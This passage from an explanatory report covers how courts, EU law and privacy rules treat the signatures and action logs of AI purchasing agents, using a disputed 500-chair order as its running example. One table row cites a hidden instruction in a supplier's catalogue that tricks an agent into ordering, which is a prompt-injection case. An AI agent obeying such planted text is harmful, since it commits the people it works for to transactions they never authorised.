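The choice of duties matters just as much. If the sourcing firm could register a duty for the owner to review every order within 30 seconds, a system such as Audita would record a breach whenever she took longer. That result would be unfair even though the calculation was correct. The parties should agree on the duties before trading starts and reject any that a person in that position couldn't realistically carry out.

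## How courts treat agents' signatures and machine records

If the shop, the sourcing firm and the supplier can't agree on who pays for the 500 chairs, a court has to decide. A valid signature or an intact log is only part of what each side must prove.

### What lawyers mean by repudiation

In cryptography, non-repudiation requires only a valid signature and a secret key. The law gives the signer more room to object. McCullagh and Caelli (2000), in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment*, argue that a person can always dispute a signature, either by calling it a forgery or by admitting it and contesting the deal on other grounds. They see no reason why people should lose this right when the signature is digital.

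| Plea | In the chair order | What the valid signature proves about it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery | A thief used the sourcing firm's key | Only that somebody used the key |
| Mistake | The sourcing agent meant to order 50 | That the signed order was for 500 |
| Fraud or duress | A hidden instruction in the supplier's catalogue tricked the agent | Nothing |
| Lack of authority | The owner had allowed only £2,000 | Nothing, unless her signed grant came with the order |

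The usual protection against a false claim that a paper signature was forged is a witness, an independent adult who watches the person sign. A digital signature normally has no such witness. Software can verify it years later, but nobody saw who used the key. The witnesses that countersign a log's tree heads don't fill this role, because they check the log, not the signer.

Some engineers and vendors nevertheless claim that their products make denial impossible. Slaw's *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012) describes a "non-repudiation" bit that designers put in the data accompanying a digital signature. Setting this bit can't remove a defence that the law provides. The certificate standard later renamed it "content commitment", which is more accurate.

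### How a technical claim moves the burden of proof

The vendors' version can still do harm if it gets into a contract or a judge accepts it. Banking offers the clearest examples. Bohm, Brown and Gladman (2000), in *Electronic Commerce*, explain that a bank must prove a handwritten instruction is genuine if it is challenged. For telephone and online banking, they found some banks adopting terms that could make customers pay for transactions they never authorised. According to the Foundation for Information Policy Research's *Who Carries the Risk of Fraud in Online and Internet Banking?*, some of these terms made customers liable unless they could prove fraud, and the worst made them liable even if they could.

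A bank's records can have a similar effect without any special clause. When a customer pays with a chip card, the card calculates an authentication code using a secret key it shares with the bank, so the code can't prove anything to an outsider. *Security Protocols and Evidence* (Murdoch and Anderson, 2014) concludes that EMV, the dominant card payment system, doesn't produce adequate evidence for resolving disputes. But customers who dispute a payment have even less evidence than the bank. In the English case *Job v Halifax* (2009), a customer denied making £2,100 of cash-machine withdrawals. The judge accepted the bank's records as proof that somebody had used the genuine card and PIN, and the customer lost.

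Murdoch and Anderson propose five principles for systems that have to produce evidence. The first, quoted in Varma's *Flaws in EMV (Chip and Pin) Card Security*, is that the parties should be able to disclose all the data and the keys needed to authenticate it, with full documentation and a chain of custody. Another is that designers should test the evidence functions before anyone relies on them. For agent records, this could mean staging a mock dispute before the agents start work, to check whether the owner's lawyer can obtain the stored orders, the key history and the harness code.

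Lawmakers have since corrected part of the imbalance. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated and accurately recorded the payment and that no technical fault affected it. A record that the card or login was used isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. Larger businesses can agree to waive this protection, but consumers and very small firms can't.

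These regulations cover the payment for the chairs but not the order. The sourcing firm's standard terms could therefore make the shop liable for every order signed with its agent's key, even if a thief used the key. The owner should refuse such a clause, or at least restrict it to orders within her £2,000 limit.

### Who is bound by what an agent does

In law, an agent is a person or firm with power to bind someone else. The sourcing firm can therefore be the shop's agent, but its software can't, even though it is called an AI agent. So a court has to decide whose act the order was, and then whether that party had power to bind the shop.

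In the United States, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Three of its sections matter most:

- **Section 9** makes an electronic record or signature attributable to a person if it was that person's act. A party can prove this in any way, including by showing how well a security procedure works.
- **Section 10** deals with changes and errors in transmission. If the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting them, and only one party followed it, that party can avoid the effects of an error that the other would have caught by following it too.
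- **Section 14** lets "electronic agents" form a contract with each other, even if nobody knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms.

The official comments treat such a program as a tool of whoever uses it. The order for 500 chairs is therefore the sourcing firm's act, even though no employee saw it. The supplier can use the signature as evidence under section 9. Under section 14, the firm can't avoid the contract by saying that its software acted alone.

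Section 10 probably won't help the firm either. If the sourcing agent misread 50 as 500, the error arose inside the firm, not in transmission. If the extra zero had instead been added in transmission, and the firm and the supplier had agreed that the sales agent would repeat every quantity back, a supplier that skipped this step couldn't hold the firm to the larger number. Section 10 also protects individuals who make a mistake while dealing with another party's program and get no chance to correct it, but here the firm was using software too.

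The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has addressed automated contracts more directly in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL observed that it can be hard to explain what an AI system did and to trace its output to a particular party's will. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated action. If they haven't, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL specifies that this person can't reject the attribution just because the outcome was unexpected.

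Attribution doesn't settle whether the shop has to pay. That depends on the law of agency, which gives roughly these results:

| Facts | Whom the supplier can probably claim against |
|---|---|
| The sourcing firm ordered in its own name | The sourcing firm |
| The firm ordered in the shop's name, and the owner had led the supplier to believe it could place orders of this size | The shop, which can then claim against the firm |
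| The firm ordered in the shop's name, but the owner had given the supplier no such impression | The firm, for claiming authority it lacked |
| The supplier knew about the £2,000 limit | Probably nobody |

Lawyers call the power in the second row apparent authority. It comes from what the owner said or did towards the supplier, so the sourcing firm can't create it with its own signature. The owner's earlier dealings with the supplier may matter more than anything in the firm's log. If she had paid without complaint for three large orders placed by the same firm, the supplier would have a good argument for apparent authority.

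A supplier also can't enforce an order that it knew was a mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller offered hare skins at a price per pound when it meant a price per skin. The English court held that the buyer must have realised the error, because the trade normally dealt by the skin. Similarly, under Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law, the other party can't rely on an automated system's action if the system's user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. An order for 500 chairs isn't obviously wrong to a furniture supplier, but the supplier could lose its case if its log contains a warning that the order was ten times larger than usual for this customer.

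Businesses can also settle these points in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft terms for this, though the European Law Institute hadn't adopted them as of the May version.

### What European law presumes

The EU goes further than the American statute by telling courts what to presume. Its eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identity and trust services, distinguishes ordinary services from qualified ones, whose providers national authorities supervise and put on an official list. A court can't reject an ordinary electronic signature just because it is electronic, but the party relying on it has to prove whatever it wants the signature to show. The qualified versions carry legal advantages:

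| Qualified service | Legal effect | What it could settle in the chair order |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The same effect as a handwritten one | Whether the owner signed the £2,000 grant |
| Seal, the equivalent for organisations | The court presumes that the data is intact and comes from the named organisation | Whether the order came from the sourcing firm |
| Time-stamp | The court presumes that the date and time are accurate | Whether the order existed before the owner cancelled |
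| Registered delivery | The court presumes that the named sender sent the data and the named recipient received it | Whether the correction reached the supplier |
| Electronic ledger | The court presumes that the records are intact and in the right order | Whether anyone rearranged the entries later |

Under eIDAS, only a human can make an electronic signature, so a sourcing agent that signs orders automatically would use its firm's seal. Most signatures that agents' harnesses make today aren't qualified, so they carry none of the presumptions that qualified signatures and seals do. Where a presumption applies, the opposing party can rebut it with evidence, for example that someone had stolen the key.

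The EU added electronic ledgers to its trust services in 2024. A qualified ledger must make any later change immediately detectable, and in practice this suggests hash chains or Merkle trees. But the legal presumption covers only the integrity and order of the records, not their truth. Registered delivery may be more useful to the owner, because it would give her the proof she lacked that her correction arrived.

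### Getting a log into an American court

A log offered as evidence has to pass several tests that people often confuse. Admissibility is whether the court will consider the log at all. Authenticity is whether the log is what the party offering it claims, and weight is how much the judge or jury believes it. American courts also consider reliability, which is whether the process that made the log produces accurate results.

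| Test | Applied to the sourcing firm's log | Does a hash chain help? |
|---|---|---|
| Admissibility | Is it relevant, and does any rule exclude it? | Only by helping with authenticity |
| Authenticity | Is this the log from 1 December, without later changes? | Yes, if an outsider kept an earlier hash |
| Reliability | Does the harness record orders accurately? | No |
| Weight | How strongly does it suggest that the shop asked for 500? | Somewhat, because it weakens the argument that someone edited the log |

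In federal courts, Rule 901 sets a low standard for authenticity. The firm needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is genuine. Under Rule 901(b)(9), it can
 provide this evidence by describing a process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result", wording that mixes authenticity with reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, found only 19 federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed authentication under Rule 901(b)(9). The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two of them. Testimony from someone who knew the system was more common, and 13 of the opinions mentioned it.

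Those few opinions are still a warning that a court may not accept a verified log without further explanation. A court in Mississippi refused to accept a UPS truck's location data based on written certificates, because the certificates didn't address the system's accuracy. Another in New York refused to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages before trial, because the government's certificate didn't establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable. The sourcing firm should therefore have an engineer explain how its harness turns an agent's tool call into a log entry, since a certificate saying that the hash chain passed its check wouldn't explain this.

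Since December 2017, two other rules have let a qualified person certify electronic evidence in writing instead of testifying. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generates, such as the log itself. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data from a device or file, which the official note says are usually checked by comparing the hash of the copy with the hash of the original. Hash comparison is therefore an established way to authenticate copies in American courts, but it requires only a single hash of the whole file. A hash chain can add evidence about the months before anyone made the copy, provided somebody outside the firm kept an old hash.

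Neither certificate shows that the log is true. An opponent can still object that certified information is unreliable (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Vermont's statute on blockchain records similarly creates a presumption that a properly registered record is authentic, but not that its contents are true. Under China's 2021 rules for online litigation, a court may find that nobody altered data after it went onto a blockchain, but the other side can still argue that the data was false before then.

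The firm might also delete the log. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge must find that a party meant to deprive its opponent of lost electronic records before telling the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to that party. A tamper-evident log can reveal that entries 40 to 45 are missing, but it usually can't show whether someone removed them to win the case or a routine clean-up deleted them. The owner would still need evidence of intent.

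### The stalled rule on AI evidence

None of these rules was written with language models in mind. Suppose the sourcing firm uses a model to analyze all three logs, and an employee with no technical training testifies that, according to the model's output, the purchasing agent was at fault. A human expert offering this opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods. The employee isn't an expert, so Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply.

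The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap and published it for comment in August 2025. It would have applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. Many commenters thought that term was too broad. In May 2026, the committee narrowed the rule to artificial intelligence, required notice to the other side, and made an expert witness the normal way to establish reliability. It then decided not to send the new version out for comment until technical experts had reviewed it.

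The rule is therefore not in force, and according to the *Texas Law Review* essay it could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest. LCJ, a group that represents defence lawyers and companies, wrote *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* for an October 2026 symposium on the draft. The symposium was to consider whether the rule was necessary at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

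Even if courts adopt Rule 707, it would probably not cover most of an agent's log. An entry that the agent ordered 500 chairs at 14:05 records an event, not the kind of opinion an expert gives. The rule would matter much more for the automated verdicts about fault that researchers are now testing. In its draft note, the committee tells judges to consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A firm that kept its prompts, model version and settings could more easily satisfy a judge on these points.

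*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) presents a different solution, proposed by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin. The hearsay rule generally bars a witness from repeating what another person said to prove that it was true. Bellin would extend this rule and its many exceptions to statements by AI. Suppose the sourcing agent logged "The shop has confirmed 500", and the firm's manager repeats this in court. No current rule directly prevents that. Under Bellin's proposal, the judge would first have to find an exception that justified admitting the statement. This seems to suit agent logs better than Rule 707 does, because the most dangerous entries are often an agent's plain assertions about what somebody else said.

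The committee is also holding back a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. A party that claims evidence was fabricated by AI would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the disputed evidence is more likely than not genuine. This would stop the supplier from dismissing a real log just by calling it fake. But the draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, so it wouldn't apply if an employee changed 50 to 500 by hand.

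### England's presumption and the Horizon convictions

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) puts this simply as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone offering a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, objected that cases might fail on technical requirements. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repeal. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000, and the presumption replaced it.

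The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu ran for its branches. Its faults made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office prosecuted branch managers. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports that courts convicted more than 900 of them between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. Because prosecutors didn't have to prove that Horizon worked, defendants had to produce evidence of its faults, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records.

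The Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems also contributed to the convictions, and the Court of Appeal relied heavily on that failure when it quashed 39 of them in 2021. An Act of Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024. Without the presumption, a rule requiring proof of reliability at the start would have forced prosecutors to look for Horizon's problems.

Horizon also shows how a log that names the wrong person can mislead a court. In 2019, the High Court found that Fujitsu's staff could insert or change a branch's transactions without the branch manager's knowledge. Such an entry could look like the manager's own work. Hash chains might have revealed changes to old entries, but not a false transaction that Fujitsu's staff entered as new.

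The presumption fits language models particularly badly. If the sourcing agent misreads 50 as 500, its computer may be working as designed. A court could correctly presume that the hardware and software were in order and still have no reason to believe what the agent wrote.

This problem is smaller in a civil claim for the £20,000. Mayer Brown points out that Parliament repealed the equivalent civil provision in 1995 and put no presumption in its place. The supplier therefore has to persuade the judge that its records are right. But under the English civil procedure rules, a party accepts that a disclosed document is authentic unless it gives notice within a set time that it wants the document proved at trial. If the owner misses that deadline, she can still argue that the supplier's log is false, but not that it is a forgery.

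Reform of the criminal presumption has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence between January and April 2025. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69 and required prosecutors to demonstrate reliability. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that by 10 March, peers expected a narrower change through the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot complained that this would leave the absurd presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how people without access to a system could show that it had failed, and called for a more careful review of the presumption later.

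Changes to procedure could require prosecutors to disclose more about their software, but they probably can't abolish the presumption, because it is part of the common law. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) acknowledged a similar limit in June when it agreed that its rules couldn't determine whether expert evidence is admissible. There is no sign that Parliament has ended the presumption since then. The Post Office is contesting the first appeal over Capture, an even older system that ran from floppy disks.

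### The nearest decided cases

No reported decision appears to have depended on the action logs of an AI agent built on a language model. US Courts (2026) published testimony from a witness who had looked for attempts to offer a generative model's conclusions as evidence without an expert, and had found none by January. Most commercial disputes settle or go to private arbitration, so parties may be arguing over such logs without any reported decision.

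In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The passenger's evidence was a screenshot with no hash or signature, which suggests that simple records are often enough when the other side offers no conflicting version.

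The more instructive case for the chair order is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led two customers' programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades. When the seller sued, the exchange argued that the trades were an obvious mistake. No person had known about the trades when they happened, so the majority considered what the seller's programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program. He hadn't set the price to exploit anyone's error, so the seller won.

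This approach works for a program whose author chose its rules, but the developer of the supplier's sales agent may never have decided how it should respond to an unusually large order. A court might then look at the instructions and settings the supplier gave the agent. If the supplier had set it to accept every order below £50,000 without a query, the owner could argue that the supplier had chosen not to notice mistakes. An action log alone wouldn't contain that evidence, so the settings need to be kept with it.

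### What the EU's AI Act requires

Vendors of agent logs mention the EU's AI Act more than any other law. Its logging duties wouldn't cover an agent that buys furniture, because they apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or serve as safety components in certain products.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
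| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer, who uses the system in its work | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 mostly specifies the purposes of logs and leaves their contents open. Logs must capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and oversee its operation. The article sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no general requirement to record prompts, tool calls or the person who authorised an action.

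Both retention periods are minimums. The logs must be kept for as long as suits the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

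Article 12 doesn't require tamper-evident logs, though vendors commonly claim it does. The text doesn't mandate hashes, signatures, outside copies or any other protection against changes, and an ordinary database table could satisfy it. The best argument for the vendors' claim comes from Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, so a regulator might expect some protection for the logs. But Article 15 wouldn't cover a provider that edited its own log, which is the main danger in a dispute between firms. Vendors can fairly say that tamper-evidence would make a log more convincing to a regulator.

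Six months is also short for a commercial dispute. In England, the supplier normally has six years to sue over an unpaid order, and most American states allow four for a sale of goods. A sourcing firm that deleted its logs after the six-month minimum could comply with the AI Act and still have no logs to defend itself with.

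## What complete action records cost in privacy and confidentiality

A firm that expects disputes has good reason to keep its agents' logs for years, with every prompt and tool result. But such a log also describes a lot of people's private affairs. Surapani and colleagues trace what can flow into an agent's tool call: the operator's and the user's instructions, retrieved documents, stored memories and the output of earlier tools. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) adds credentials and payment information to the list of things people entrust to ChatGPT. In the chair order, the sourcing firm's log might hold the following:

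| Contents | Example | Who could misuse it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The owner needs the chairs before an event on 12 December | The supplier could refuse her a discount because she is in a hurry |
| Retrieved documents | A staff email about which chairs to buy | An employer could use it to watch how staff work |
| Other people's data | The email mentions an employee's back injury | A litigant could obtain it in a lawsuit that has nothing to do with the employee |
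| Credentials | A token that lets the agent place orders | An intruder could place orders of their own |
| Trade terms | The prices the supplier gives other customers | A rival could undercut the supplier |
| Names and times | Who bought what, and when | A state could look for everyone who bought a certain product |

A harness usually resends the earlier conversation with each call to the model, so an email that the agent read once can appear in dozens of log entries, which makes it harder to remove later.

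### The ChatGPT logs

Logs kept for one purpose can become evidence in a lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other publishers brought similar claims. They wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI kept these logs to run its service and normally removed chats within 30 days of a user deleting them.

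In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not commit to doing so. On 13 May, she ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *Order*).

OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says the order covered most consumer accounts and many business customers. It didn't affect customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or answers. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. Willison's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (2025) notes that logs already saved under the order remained accessible, and that OpenAI had to keep data from accounts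 the newspaper had flagged.

The parties also fought over how many chats OpenAI should hand over. According to Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, the publishers asked for 120 million, OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted. OpenAI then proposed to search those 20 million for the publishers' works and produce only the matches. Wang rejected this and, on 7 November 2025, ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the publishers' claims.

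Wang answered that chats without copied articles are still relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that Wang considered sufficient: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and limiting the parties' use of the data through a protective order. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats, which *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes as recently discovered.

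Wang's reasoning on relevance is sound, because nobody can work out how common copying is from a sample that contains only copies. But the millions of people who wrote the other chats weren't parties to the case, and removing names from free text protects them only partly. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of user names, and reporters at The New York Times soon identified one woman from her searches.

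Removing too much can make records useless as evidence. In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers are known in the case, asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted or compressed billions of conversations and redacted the 20 million so heavily that they were "unusable". CADE Project's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case* reports that OpenAI rejected the allegations. There is no sign of a ruling yet.

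A shop owner whose agent uses a hosted model could likewise have her prompts disclosed in a dispute between strangers. A zero-retention agreement would prevent this, but it would also remove the provider's copy of the prompts, which is the best check on whether the sourcing firm's log is accurate.

### Guessing what a hash stands for

To avoid exposing private or confidential data, Sharif's draft format keeps only SHA-256 hashes of an agent's inputs and outputs. But a hash offers little protection if the original has few possible values.

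Suppose a rival of the supplier gets a log that contains only a hash of the order's amount. The rival assumes that the amount is a whole number of pounds, up to a million, and does the following:

1. It hashes 1, then 2, then 3, and so on up to 1,000,000.
2. It compares each result with the hash in the log.
3. At 20,000 the two match, so the order was for £20,000.

An ordinary laptop can compute millions of these hashes per second, so the search takes less than a second. Hashing the quantity and the price together wouldn't help, because a thousand possible quantities and a thousand possible prices also make a million combinations.

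In Sharif's worked example, the hash of the agent's reasoning begins with 6b86b273ff34fce1, as does the SHA-256 hash of the single character "1". The hash of the arguments for a sanctions check begins like the hash of an empty message. These inputs are obviously placeholders, but anyone can recognise a short or common input from a real log by comparing its hash with the hashes of likely inputs.

The firm can fix this by adding a salt, a random number that it hashes together with the amount and keeps out of the log. With the toy function that takes the remainder after dividing by 97, £20,000 on its own always gives 18. If the firm puts the salt 31 in front, it hashes 3120000 and gets 92. A rival who sees 92 can't tell what the amount was, because the salt 79 with £2,000 also gives 92.

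A real salt might have 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 values. At a trillion guesses per second, trying every salt with one amount would take around 10^19 years. A real hash function also prevents the firm from finding a second salt and amount that give the same hash, so it can't later pretend that the order was for £2,000. In a dispute, the firm gives the judge the amount and the salt, and the judge repeats the calculation.

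The sourcing firm needs a new salt for every entry. If it reused one, two orders for the same amount would have the same hash, and an outsider could see that the shop had repeated its order. The shop should also keep a copy of each salt, because otherwise the firm could claim to have lost it, and the entry could not be checked.

### What certificate logs gave away

Salting hides an entry's contents but not its existence. Certificate Transparency shows how much outsiders can learn from names alone. Its logs publish the full name of every site so that monitors can search for it. If the furniture supplier gets certificates for payroll.chairs.example and spring-sale.chairs.example, anyone who searches the logs for chairs.example can learn that the supplier has a payroll server and is planning a sale.

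Attackers use this information quickly. For *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018), Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues set up decoy sites and found that scanners used the logs to pick targets within minutes of a certificate being issued. The supplier can hide such names with a wildcard certificate, which covers any name with one extra part in front of chairs.example, such as payroll.chairs.example, without listing it. But firms often put the same wildcard certificate and private key on several servers, so an attacker who breaks into one can impersonate them all.

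A public log of agent actions would have the same problem even if it hashed and salted every order. If each entry named the buyer and the supplier, the supplier's competitors could compile a list of its customers.

### Erasing personal data from an append-only log

Suppose the employee with the back injury asks the sourcing firm to erase that email from its log. Articles 16 and 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) give people a right to have their data corrected or erased. Privacy World's *From Blocks to Rights* (2025) explains that unchangeable records are also hard to reconcile with Article 5, which limits how much data an organisation collects and how long it can keep that data, and with Article 25, which requires data protection by design.

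If the firm deletes the entry, the log fails its integrity check, just as it would after tampering. If other people hold copies of the log, the firm can't delete the entry from those copies.

The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data needed for a legal claim. The firm could therefore probably keep the order for 500 chairs while the dispute lasts. Keeping an employee's medical details for six years in case somebody sues would be much harder to justify. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so it doesn't cover the supplier's prices as such.

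This conflict is hardest to resolve on blockchains. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* in July 2026. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* reports that they differ little from the April 2025 draft and that the EDPB does not accept the technology's difficulties as an excuse for non-compliance. The draft's main advice, as summarised in 2B Advice's *Blockchain and GDPR* (2025), is that organisations should store personal data outside the blockchain as far as possible and put only references on it, such as hashes. Even hashed or encrypted data can still be personal data.

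The EDPB also recommends permissioned blockchains, where somebody controls who may take part. In its report on the public consultation (EDPB, 2026), it kept this recommendation despite objections, because such a blockchain makes it easier to decide who is responsible for complying with the GDPR. A Merkle-tree log with a single named operator should have the same advantage.

Whether a salted hash is personal data may depend on who holds it. In July 2026, the EDPB published draft guidelines on anonymisation that take account of *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 judgment by the EU's highest court. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. By that test, a salted hash of the employee's email would probably remain personal data for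 the sourcing firm, which has the email and the salt, but might be anonymous for an outside log operator with no realistic way of getting either. An unsalted hash of a guessable fact would be much harder to defend as anonymous.

### Ways to remove or hide entries

The sourcing firm could follow the EDPB's advice by keeping the email in an ordinary database and putting only its salted hash in the log. To erase the email, the firm deletes it and its salt. The hash stays, so the log still passes its check, but without the salt nobody can use the hash to test guesses. The entry still reveals its time and any names left unhashed. The larger drawback is that the firm can delete an inconvenient order just as easily. The shop can protect itself by keeping its own copy, but that gives an intruder two databases to attack.

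The firm could instead encrypt each entry with its own key, as Schneier and Kelsey's scheme does, and calculate the hashes from the encrypted version. Destroying the key then makes the entry unreadable without breaking the hash chain. This works even when outsiders hold copies of the log, provided that none of them has the key. A forgotten backup of the key or a future weakness in the cipher would undo the erasure, and outsiders can still see the entry's length and time. Because one entry often concerns several people, the firm also has to decide in advance which details need separate keys. If a single key covers the whole chair order, erasing the employee's details would also erase the quantity.

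In Sharif's format, a tombstone replaces a deleted record. It keeps the old record's identifier, time and link to the previous record, and gives a reason for the deletion. The next record in the chain contains a hash of the original, which the tombstone doesn't match, so the tombstone also stores the original's hash to let a checker accept the break.

The hash stored in the tombstone can help someone guess what the firm deleted. Most of the deleted record's other fields are easy to work out from neighbouring records, so a guesser may only need to try different actions and arguments. If the original record was signed, the tombstone also keeps the signature, which provides a second way to confirm a guess. Salting the arguments would prevent most of this.

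Tombstones also make fraud possible. The sourcing firm could delete the instruction for 50 chairs and falsely cite an erasure request, since the firm itself records the reason for each deletion. A checker would see that a record had been deleted, but not whether anyone had asked for its removal. The firm should have to produce the request, or a regulator's or auditor's signed confirmation that it exists.

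**Selective disclosure.** Some disputes need only part of a record. The firm can salt and hash each field separately, combine the hashes in a small Merkle tree, and sign the root. To prove the quantity, it reveals "500", that field's salt and a short inclusion proof:

| Field | What the judge receives |
|---|---|
| Buyer | A hash |
| Quantity | 500, with its salt |
| Price | A hash |
| Delivery address | A hash |

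The judge can check that the signed order was for 500 chairs without learning the price. However, two people who see different parts of the order can tell from the root that both parts belong to the same order. A more serious problem is that the firm chooses what to reveal. It might prove the quantity but withhold a field marked "awaiting confirmation". The judge therefore needs to see the names of all the fields and have the power to demand the contents of any that are withheld.

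**Provable deletion.** Crosby and Wallach address a different worry, that a firm might pass off the removal of evidence as routine deletion. Their method, safe deletion, relies on the labels that their Merkle trees can carry. When the parties set up the log, they agree on a rule for which entries the logger must keep. The logger may then replace a whole branch with its hash and label if the label shows that the branch contains nothing the rule protects.

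Suppose the sourcing firm must keep every entry worth more than £1,000 in its seven-entry log. The branch with the lamps, stools and shelves is labelled £500, so the firm can delete all three orders and show an auditor the label. It can't delete the £2,000 instruction for 50 chairs, because every branch containing it is labelled at least £2,000.

For privacy, a deletion date would be a more useful label. Each branch would carry the latest deletion date among the entries below it, so an auditor could confirm that the firm had deleted only entries that had reached their date.

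Crosby and Wallach tested safe deletion on four million log messages, keeping only those from one computer. This left 1.92% of the messages in a tree 2.29% of its original size, which the logger built in 14 seconds. The labels remain visible, so anyone can see that the deleted orders were worth at most £500. The logger also can no longer produce proofs for tree heads issued within a deleted stretch, so auditors have to finish checking those before the deletion. Because the parties fix the labels in advance, the method suits planned deletion better than an unexpected request from one employee.

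Key-transparency systems publish logs of the encryption keys people use for private messaging, so that a dishonest operator can't secretly swap a key. CONIKS, a 2015 design, showed how to do this without publishing a list of users, and WhatsApp now uses a similar method. CONIKS depends on a verifiable random function (VRF), which works like a hash function that only the holder of a private key can calculate but whose output anyone can check.

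Suppose the purchasing agent's name hashes to 93. With the miniature RSA key from earlier, the log operator applies the private key to 93 and gets 37, and the hash of 37 determines where the agent's entry goes in the tree. A supplier that looks up the agent receives 37 and checks it by applying the public key, which gives 93. An outsider with a copy of the tree can guess the agent's name and calculate 93, but can't test the guess because they can't calculate 37 without the private key.

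This would suit a public register of which agents may buy for which firms. The operator still knows every name and sees who looks up whom. Outsiders can send it guesses one at a time unless it limits requests, and they can usually tell roughly how many entries there are. Commonly used VRFs also rely on RSA or elliptic curves. Anyone who broke these could recover the operator's private key from its public key and then test names against every old copy of the tree.

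### How much to record

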